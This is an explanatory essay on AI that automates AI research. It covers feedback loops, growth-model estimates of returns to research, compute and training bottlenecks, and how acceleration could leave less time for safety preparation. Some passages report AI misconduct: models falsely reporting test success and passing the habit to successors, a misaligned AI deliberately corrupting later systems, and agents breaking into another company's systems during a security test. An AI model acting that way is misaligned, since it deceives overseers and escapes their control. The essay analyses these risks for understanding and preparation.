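# AI that speeds up AI research: the risk of dangerous capabilities arriving sooner without deliberate misuse

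## How faster AI research can cause harm that nobody intends

AI research automation means using AI systems for AI research and development work that people used to do, from writing code to choosing experiments. The leading AI companies already depend on it because it gets them better systems sooner. But dangerous abilities tend to arrive along with useful ones, so if both come early, the people who have to prepare for the dangerous ones get less time than they planned on. The *Technical primer*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026, explains this concern for general readers.

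Building a new AI model takes several kinds of specialist. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* describes data scientists who work on the theory, coders who put it into practice, and systems engineers who get what works on a toy model to run at production scale. It also describes staff who look for training data and safety teams who check the trained models. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, picking the next idea).

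Automation has gone further in carrying out AI research than in directing it. Anthropic reported that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still fell well short of them at choosing goals. AISI describes a similar split across the industry. Agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) write and run code, repair research infrastructure and conduct experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

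### The feedback loop and how to measure it

Unlike a new drug, a new AI model can help with the research that produces the next one. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. It is "full" when no human work is needed. AISI uses the term only for the full version, while Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it even where people still do almost everything. AI companies disagree in the same way, according to Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, so a company's announcement that it is close to recursive self-improvement can mean very different things.

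In a classic 1965 paper, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine than itself. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and to leave human intelligence far behind.

An intelligence explosion, as the term is now used, is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps accelerating for some time. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, describes years of progress compressed into months or less. They reason that only thousands of people do frontier AI research today, but a company can copy an AI researcher and run the copies in parallel, which could add the equivalent of millions more. Semafor's *Research and development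 of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) cites a survey of 25 AI experts in which all but two thought that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. That result shows only that they think an explosion is possible. Ord allows for cases where self-improvement only multiplies the speed of progress by some fixed amount, or where the gains soon fizzle out. Most of the harms below need only a moderate speed-up.

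Software progress is improvement in AI from better algorithms, data and methods, with computing hardware held fixed. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency gained from software progress. A company that triples its chips and also gets the same results from half the computation has six times the effective compute. Automated research can improve software without waiting for new chip factories, which is why Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) focuses on a software feedback loop.

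Uplift is how much more a researcher or team produces with AI than without it. People often confuse it with the progress multiplier, which is the pace of overall AI progress divided by the pace in a stated reference period. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated an uplift of about 4, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. The progress multiplier seems to be smaller. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's research and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3.

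Some such gap is expected because a researcher who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish and for colleagues to review the code. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further and warns against equating the delegation of tasks with faster progress, let alone with recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion. Each of those claims needs its own evidence. The last term, "timeline", means a forecast of when a stated AI capability will arrive. A progress multiplier above 1 shortens timelines.

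### Why this is not misuse

In misuse, a person who wants to do harm turns to an AI system for help, as when a criminal asks a model to write malware. The usual defences are designed to stop such a person. The model refuses the request, or the company spots the account and closes it.

Those defences do not limit the speed of research. The users here are the company's own staff, and their requests are individually harmless. One engineer wants a training run to stop crashing, another wants an experiment done by Friday, and their manager wants to release a model before a competitor does. A safety filter should not block any of these requests, and the harm comes from how quickly the work as a whole moves.

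The risk of dangerous capabilities arriving early can combine with the risk of deliberate misuse. If an AI system capable of serious cyberattacks exists two years earlier than anyone expected, a criminal may well use it. That would be misuse, but the hospital or power company under attack would have no defence ready because the capability came early, which can happen without anyone at the AI company intending it.

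### The routes from speed to harm

Faster AI research can cause unintended harm most directly by advancing dual-use abilities, which serve both harmless and harmful ends. AISI gives offensive cyber operations and biological misuse as examples of what faster research would bring forward. An AI system that is good at finding faults in a company's own code has much of the skill needed to find faults in other people's. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme to get such flaws fixed. That work was defensive, but an attacker with an equally capable model could find many of the same flaws.

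AISI is concerned that capabilities could advance faster than the work of measuring them, assessing the risks, and developing and testing safeguards. METR's main test gauges how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. Mythos Preview's result was at least 16 hours, already near the upper limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. AISI's directors told the prime minister in a November 2026 letter that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will suffice for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

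Laws change even more slowly. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, warn that gains could come faster than institutions can absorb them. Ord argues that if each new model is a bigger jump over the last, society loses the chance to learn from the damage that middling systems do before it has to face powerful ones. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that a burst of progress would leave less time to deal with problems as different as job losses, authoritarian misuse and AI systems with the wrong goals.

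People inside the companies may also come to understand less of how a system was built. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and human review had become a bottleneck. A company in that position can slow down, review less carefully, or hand the review to AI as well. Anthropic has an automated reviewer read every proposed change, and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This improves on human review, which had missed those bugs, but by that estimate the automated reviewer would have missed the other two thirds too. Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* reports that Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, fears engineers will become "rubber stamps" when they cannot check the AI agents' work in time.

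Flaws that the reviewers miss in one model may pass to later ones. AISI notes that as AI systems do a larger share of the work, each generation shapes the next more. Suppose a model has a slight tendency to report success when a test has failed. If it helps write the tests and training data for its successor, the successor may learn the same habit, and the tests that should reveal the habit will have been written partly by a model that has it. Anthropic thinks the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound in this way, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

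Two worse variants involve deliberate action by an AI or a person. Ord raises the possibility that a single AI system with bad goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have insider access to a company's code, data and models, so an outsider who compromised one could subtly influence later systems. There is little evidence of flaws passing unnoticed through several generations, and this route is more conjectural than the others. Individual agents have behaved badly, though. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security test in 2026.

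Rivalry makes all of this worse, and software progress adds to rivalry because it is easier to hide than a new data centre, which is a large building with a large electricity supply. A better training method may be a few hundred lines of code on a private server. Anthropic observes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever carries on in secret while others pause could inherit the lead. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that companies also tend to use new models in their own research before the public sees them. Sarma and colleagues add that no company reports systematically on how much of its research AI does.

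So each company has to guess how fast its competitors are moving. It could lose its lead if it underestimates them but only gives up some caution if it overestimates them, so it hurries, and its competitors reason the same way. Chan and colleagues at GovAI expect the stakes of that guess to rise, because an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. They think even the prospect of a decisive lead could draw in governments and provoke international conflict.

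### A worked example

Suppose that preparing for some dangerous ability takes 24 calendar months. Researchers have to build a test for it, develop safeguards and check that they work, and lawmakers and software vendors have to act too. Suppose also that, at the pace of the reference period, AI would take 36 months to reach that ability.

At a progress multiplier of 1, the ability arrives after 36 months, 12 months after the preparation is finished. At a multiplier of 2, it arrives after 18 months, 6 months too early. In general, it arrives after 36 months divided by the multiplier, so a multiplier of 1.5 leaves no time to spare. METR's range for the real multiplier includes values below and above 1.5. At 1.3, the preparation would finish almost four months before the ability arrives, and at 3 it would finish a year after.

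The example assumes that preparation always takes 24 months. AI could speed up preparation too, and the last column of the table shows the margin if it speeds up preparation and capabilities equally.

| Progress multiplier | Ability arrives after | Margin, preparation at normal speed | Margin, preparation equally faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 24 months | none | 8 months |
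| 2 | 18 months | 6 months too late | 6 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 12 months too late | 4 months |

Suppose a dangerous ability is 36 months away and the safety work needed to prepare for it takes 24 months, leaving a margin of 12 months. If AI speeds up both equally, the safety work still finishes first, but the margin shrinks, leaving less time to deal with a failed test or a slow parliament. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research, the ability arrives in 18 months. Safety work then has to go a third faster than its original pace to finish by that date, and four times as fast to keep the 12-month margin.

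Assuming a constant multiplier is also optimistic. Suppose progress runs at the old pace for a year and then triples. At the end of that year, preparation needs another 12 months and the dangerous capability is 24 months away at the old pace, so preparation seems to be on time. But at triple speed the capability arrives in 8 months, and preparation finishes 4 months late. Anyone who waited for proof of acceleration before speeding up preparation would have very little time left to do it. This is one reason for companies to set thresholds in advance, as Anthropic has done for a doubling of the pace of progress.

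### Whether safety work can keep up

The same automation has large benefits, including for safety research. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored on how much it closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor (0%) and a strong model trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, using roughly $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

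Defenders also benefit, because if AI finds a flaw first, they can fix it before an attack. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to bring forward breakthroughs in science and industry, and Anthropic hopes for faster clinical trials of lifesaving drugs. Delay can also harm people who are waiting for those drugs.

Whether the net effect is good therefore depends on whether safety work speeds up as much as capabilities do. Ord thinks the processes that create risk would probably gain more than those that reduce it. The supervision experiment gives some support to both sides. Agents did very well when someone had supplied a clear score, and plenty of safety research can be set up that way. The weak point was moving from a small test to the systems people actually use, which safety depends on.

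Narayanan is more hopeful. He expects people to remain a bottleneck, doing the hard-to-specify work between the tasks they hand over to AI. He welcomes this because it keeps people involved often enough to stay in control. He thinks full recursive self-improvement could end that control, so he would focus regulation there.

Some preparation will hardly speed up. Anthropic acknowledges that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or make an election happen sooner. Within weeks of the start of Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview was finding software flaws faster than people could patch them.

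## The feedback loop in growth models

Economists have long modelled how research effort turns into technical progress, and many models of automated AI research use their equations. The earlier worked example assumed that automating AI research raises the pace of progress by a fixed multiple. Growth models drop that assumption and describe whether the pace would settle at a new level, fall back or keep rising once AI does the research.

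### Deriving the condition for acceleration

The standard equation goes back to a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much useful work AI software gets out of a given amount of computing. Let L be the research labour that goes into improving it. The growth rate of S, written g, is then:

g = k L^λ S^(−β)

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding parallel labour speeds up progress. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Economists usually put λ below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for one another. At λ = 0.6, doubling the labour multiplies g by about 1.52. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find once researchers have found the easy ones. At β = 0.5, each doubling of S divides g by about 1.41 if the labour stays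 the same.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore slows down, and a field has to keep hiring to keep its pace. Full automation removes the need to hire. Suppose AI does all the research and the hardware is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of L, and folding the constant of proportionality into k, gives:

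g = k S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, every improvement in software raises the growth rate. If λ is smaller, growth slows. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, so the dividing line is r = 1.

The same ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so researchers can estimate r from historical data. When labour and software both grow at steady rates, the two effects in the first equation have to cancel out, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of labour. If research effort doubles every 12 months and software efficiency doubles every 8 months, r is 1.5.

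Suppose the first doubling of S after full automation takes 6 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 3.2 months | about 45 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | the same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 11% longer | 15.3 months | about 100 months |

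Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. The gap between the rows then widens quickly, because the next ten doublings would take about 22 months at r = 1.2 and about 283 months at r = 0.8. At r = 1.2 the equation gives infinite efficiency after about 90 months, so it must stop being accurate before then.

The equation has no term for the computing power that experiments use, the research tasks that AI cannot do, or the time it takes to train a new model, all of which could slow the loop. It treats r as constant, though r must eventually fall below 1 because software cannot improve without limit. It also leaves out the additional chips that companies will probably keep buying, which would speed up the loop. In the equation, AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. Ord says it describes a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower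 bound, since AI could also do research that raises its own intelligence.

### The initial jump and what follows it

When AI takes over the research, L jumps from the size of the human workforce to the number of AI researchers the company's chips can run, and g jumps too. This one-off speed-up happens at any value of r, but r determines whether the pace then rises or falls.

AI could enormously increase the labour available for research. GovAI starts from OpenAI's capacity to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a person's daily research work, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that an expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second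 of an expert's. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

The pace of progress would rise by much less than the amount of research labour. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, considered replacing every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. This would multiply labour by 900, but in a simple growth model software progress became only about 15 times as fast, since parallel researchers get in each other's way and experiments still need chips. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden settled on a median of 8 times and a range from 2 to 32, partly because earlier, weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest gains.

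If r is exactly 1, the pace stays at its new level. Ord points out that even this could be dangerous, because a lasting tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of progress at the human pace every year.

If r is below 1, the loop fades, but it can still produce large gains first. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the jump has cut the first doubling time to a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a bit under a year. They compare this, very roughly, with what today's best systems gain in a year from software and hardware together, though the starting point would be AI that can already do all of AI research.

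If r is above 1, the loop sustains itself, and each doubling takes less time than the last until something else slows progress. If the first doubling again takes one month and r is 3, the second takes 19 days and the fifth takes less than 5 days.

### Published estimates of r

Eth and Davidson's March 2025 study for the research group Forethought took its figures for r from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch compared the growth in a field's algorithmic efficiency with the growth in its number of researchers. For image recognition between 2012 and 2022, the median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that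 solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson gave image recognition more weight than the other fields because it is closer to the cutting edge of AI.

Davidson and Houlden began with the image recognition figure and adjusted it for what would differ after full automation.

| Adjustment | Median r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (image recognition estimate) | 1.4 |
| Up, because more efficient training also yields more capable AI | 2.8 |
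| Up, because of improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Down, because computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Down, because researchers no longer get new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Down, because returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Their range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, and they think there is about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump. The median ends near its starting value only because large adjustments in both directions nearly cancel, and several of those adjustments are guesses. A reader who doubted only the first adjustment would halve the estimate at that step and end up with a feedback loop that fades.

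Their full model also gives software a ceiling, and r falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Much of this acceleration comes from the initial jump, since at their median values each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, even before r starts to fall. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers.

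Newer estimates are no more certain. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, warn that the data and assumptions behind the debate are weaker than most people realise. According to GovAI, their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. The 90% intervals are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes a fading loop.

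GovAI averages the central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and nothing else slows progress, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months. This timing depends on λ as well as on r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. With λ at 0.6 and r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about 37 months.

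GovAI also estimates that the automated workforce would grow 100-fold over months or years even if efficiency kept improving only at its current pace, and this estimate needs the same care. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The estimate is based on the price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability, which has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a 100-fold gain takes between 8 and 25 months, or somewhat longer after excluding the part of the price decline that comes from cheaper hardware.

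A workforce 100 times as large would not make progress 100 times as fast. By the time software has improved enough to support that workforce, new ideas are also harder to find. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the growth rate would be only 58% higher than at the start of full automation. It would be six times as high with GovAI's average values, and half as high in the r = 0.8 case.

### Whether data on human researchers can predict AI researchers

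All of these estimates come from fields where people did the research. Critics can fairly object that nobody has observed millions of copies of an AI system doing research, so past values of r may be weak evidence of its value when AI systems do the work.

Eth and Davidson reply that r relates research effort to progress, whoever supplies the effort, so full automation is the special case in which AI supplies all of it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues make a similar assumption explicitly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They combine human labour, AI labour and computing power for experiments into a single measure of research effort, which lets them use historical data on human research to calibrate the effect of AI research.

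This reply is more convincing for β than for λ. β reflects how quickly the easy ideas run out, which seems to depend mostly on the subject and less on whether a person or a machine is looking for them. λ reflects how well researchers work in parallel, which depends on the researchers. A million copies of one model might all have the same idea, or they might share results far better than people do.

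The reply also does not address some problems with the data. GovAI notes that computing power grew rapidly over the period behind the estimates, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. That would make the true r lower. The estimates also measure the efficiency of training AI systems, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of running them. Economists have tested these equations on technologies that improved by a few percent a year, far more slowly than AI would improve in an intelligence explosion.

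Other errors bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run. They also count a gain in ability as an increase in the number of researchers, though perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace a genius. It is therefore unclear whether the published values are too high or too low.

### How far an accelerating loop could run

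The equation lets software improve continuously, with each tiny gain feeding straight back into research. Ord's August 2026 paper replaces this with separate rounds. In each round an AI system improves its successor, and the length of the round is the generation time. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, a different quantity from λ/β, but it passes 1 at the same point.)

He proves that capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if two conditions hold. The gains from all the rounds must add up without limit, and the rounds must shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period, however large the gain from each.

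Ord illustrates the second condition with a toy model from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers design the chips they run on. If the first doubling of chip speed takes 2 years, the researchers then think twice as fast and the next doubling takes 1 year, then half a year, and so on, reaching infinite speed after 4 years. But if no doubling can take less than 3 months, the doubling time reaches that minimum after 3 years and 9 months, and from then on chip speed grows exponentially, 16-fold a year, instead of becoming infinite.

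Ord thinks a floor of this kind is likely. He sketches an explosion in which growth starts at the human pace, accelerates as AI shortens the rounds, settles into a much faster exponential rate, and slows as capability nears some limit.

Ord's results also make r a weaker warning sign. Suppose a company found its AI improving by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Under the standard equation, rising growth rates mean that the process is on course to reach infinity. Ord shows that the same figures fit a milder process that never does, and that no measurement over a limited period can distinguish the two. A measured r above 1 is still evidence of acceleration, but it is little guide to how long the acceleration would last. To judge that, he would want to know how far generation times can fall, and he suggests that governments could require leading companies to report theirs.

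### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

So far r has been used alone, because full automation makes research effort rise in step with software efficiency. AI does only part of the research today, so the same gain in efficiency adds less effort. Cunningham and colleagues model this situation. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training hardware. In their model, this happens if r multiplied by the responsiveness of research effort to software efficiency is above 1.

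They take r to be about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The loop therefore keeps going only if tripling efficiency also triples research effort. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By their figures, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points, so each point has to increase research effort by roughly 15%.

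The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's models improved by 16 points between February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Even if AI gave no uplift at the start of that period and the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported is correct, each point raised productivity by only 9%. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure too high and conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself. Progress continues at its current pace because companies keep adding people and chips. But Cunningham and colleagues also think each point now adds more than it used to, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

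The conclusion depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. One estimate they cite, which covers the whole process of developing a model, is that efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. At that rate, each point needs to add only about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself if the fourfold uplift were real. A threefold uplift would fall just short. The companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

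Even a loop that passes the threshold may drop back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of model development than others. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the computing power and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, overall efficiency would only double, and the spurt would then end.

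They also think an acceleration is more likely to start in narrow abilities, such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, than across the whole economy. A narrow acceleration could still make some dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. An AI system that looks for flaws in software can often test immediately whether an attack works, so offensive hacking may well be among the first abilities to improve.

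## What limits the speed-up: compute, unautomated tasks and training time

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion argue that limits left out of the basic growth equation will make progress much slower than millions of automated researchers could otherwise achieve.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. The same arithmetic applies to research. Let p be the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s how many times faster that share becomes. Amdahl's law is:

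speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI does 80% of a 100-hour job 10 times faster. The job now takes 28 hours, with 20 for the part AI cannot help with and 8 for the rest, so it is done about 3.6 times faster. If AI instead does 90% of the job instantly, the other 10 hours remain. The job is then done 10 times faster, and AI cannot raise that figure without taking on some of the remaining 10%.

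The maximum speed-up rises as AI takes over more tasks, reaching 20 times when p is 95% and 100 times when p is 99%. GovAI cites a growth model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an intelligence explosion even if some tasks remain unautomated. But nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much they will slow down the rest.

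Amdahl's law also assumes that a team keeps doing the same mix of work. But a researcher who can get code with little effort may run ten rough analyses where only one careful analysis was practical before. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At σ = 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, and the standard formula reduces to Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.5, the speed-up in the first example is 4.9 instead of 3.6, and the ceiling in the second is 100 instead of 10. At σ = 1, the first speed-up is 6.3 and there is no ceiling.

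Anthropic's code output gives a rough idea of σ. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged about 8 times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI. If code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, code output could at most have doubled, because even eliminating coding time would only double the time for other work. Kwa infers that σ is probably at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that AI had made coding more than 23 times faster and that researchers now spent less than 17% of their time on it. The inference depends on the extra code being worth writing, and some of Kwa's colleagues do not accept the analysis.

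### Computing power for experiments

An AI system can set up an experiment in minutes, but running it still requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, a million new AI researchers would have to share the chips that human researchers use now.

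Thought can replace some of this computing power. Researchers with time to spare can look for bugs before they launch a run, try an idea on a small model first, stop a failing run early and pick the experiments that will teach them most. To model how far this goes, economists often combine labour L and compute K in one formula for the pace of research, Y:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

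The table shows how many times faster research becomes in this formula if labour grows and compute does not.

| σ | 100 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.83 | 6 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Epoch AI once illustrated how compute could limit the speed-up by using a study of American manufacturing, which put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited number of superhuman researchers would make software progress only 5 or 6 times faster. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out this argument and gives several reasons to doubt that such estimates apply to AI research. The estimates often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital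 varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. They measure the effect of hiring more workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and think faster. AI researchers also routinely learn from small, inexpensive versions of their product, which has no equivalent in a factory.

Forethought thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so compute would matter little in the early stages. That seems a bit generous, since 1,000 times the labour gives a speed-up of 10 at the low end of that range and 32 at the high end. But its overall estimate is cautious, with a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

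Better software also increases the supply of experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could object that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs matter. Forethought replies that the number of those the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, and algorithms kept improving anyway.

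That history is less reassuring if the growth in compute was producing the improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, on which today's language models are built, and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes save proportionally more computation in larger training runs, so algorithms may have seemed to improve steadily because the runs kept growing. With hardware fixed, such gains would be harder to repeat. The 88% figure relies on extrapolating from small experiments to large models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that some earlier analyses ignored this dependence on scale but also underestimated the overall pace of software progress, and these errors push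 in opposite directions.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their results ranged from companies needing inputs in fixed proportions to companies being able to readily replace one input with another. The result depends largely on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, which nobody knows. If they do, according to GovAI, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion.

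More statistics of this kind may not help much, because companies have been adding researchers and chips at the same time. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending and, in a model with σ = 1, treat that share as compute's weight in research. Holding compute fixed then cuts the effective returns to research, r, to a third of their estimated values, which puts all of their central estimates below 1.

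Two experiments could help show how much compute limits AI research. A company could give randomly chosen researchers larger or smaller compute budgets and compare what they discover. It could also check how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The second experiment is expensive because testing a method at the largest scale requires a training run at that scale, which few organisations can afford.

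*TasteVal* (2026) measures, under controlled conditions, how much compute AI systems can save by choosing better experiments. It expresses the quality of a system's choices as a compute multiplier. Since the release of GPT-5.2, this multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points that models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% confidence interval: 3.1 to 8.8 points). If the same rate applied inside AI companies, better judgement would work like a growing supply of chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that improving judgement could sustain an accelerating loop by itself. But the results from test tasks may not carry over to frontier research, which may reward a different kind of judgement.

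### Waiting for training runs and real-world tests

Training a leading model can take three months or more. Suppose each generation needs three months of research followed by three months of training. If AI makes the research 10 times faster, the cycle shrinks from six months to 3.3, so new generations arrive only 1.8 times as often.

Experiments also cause delays, because researchers often need the result of one before they can design the next. Ho and Whitfill object that the standard growth equation allows unlimited progress in five minutes if enough researchers work at once. They discuss an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell in which the current quality of software limits how much a sudden burst of research can achieve.

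Companies can avoid a long training run by training an existing model further instead of starting again. They can also use more efficient methods to finish sooner. If training becomes four times as efficient, a run that took three months takes about three weeks for the same result. A company might prefer to spend the full three months and get a much better model, in which case new generations would come no more often but each would be a bigger improvement. A minimum training time therefore limits how often new models appear more than how much each one improves, which is why growth can still be very fast in Ord's analysis even when generations cannot keep getting shorter. GovAI found no direct evidence on how far these workarounds can go.

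Tests outside the computer are harder to speed up. A model learning to program can make thousands of attempts and get quick feedback on which ones work. In biology, the feedback may have to come from laboratory experiments, which are slower, more expensive and less clear. GovAI also cites a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Companies therefore increasingly train models on the models' own attempts, which works best where a computer can check the answer.

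Forethought replies in a separate article that software progress includes learning more from less data. An AI system working entirely inside a data centre might invent a learning method that needs far fewer examples, and the method would probably also help with real-world tasks. A model could then learn from fewer laboratory tests, though each test would take as long as before.

### Why capability and efficiency both matter

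*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that the standard equation combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. In the model, AI researchers run on a fixed stock of chips and work alongside a fixed number of people.

A self-sustaining acceleration requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks much faster, but research still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks. For example, chips that supply the equivalent of 1,000 researchers still supply 1,000 after AI learns to do twice as many kinds of work.

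Each condition has its own version of r, which must be above 1. Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Tadepalli uses these rates to calculate an r of 1.07 for efficiency, which is barely high enough.

The capability calculation uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time:

capability returns = (k × s × h) / ((1 − σ) × n)

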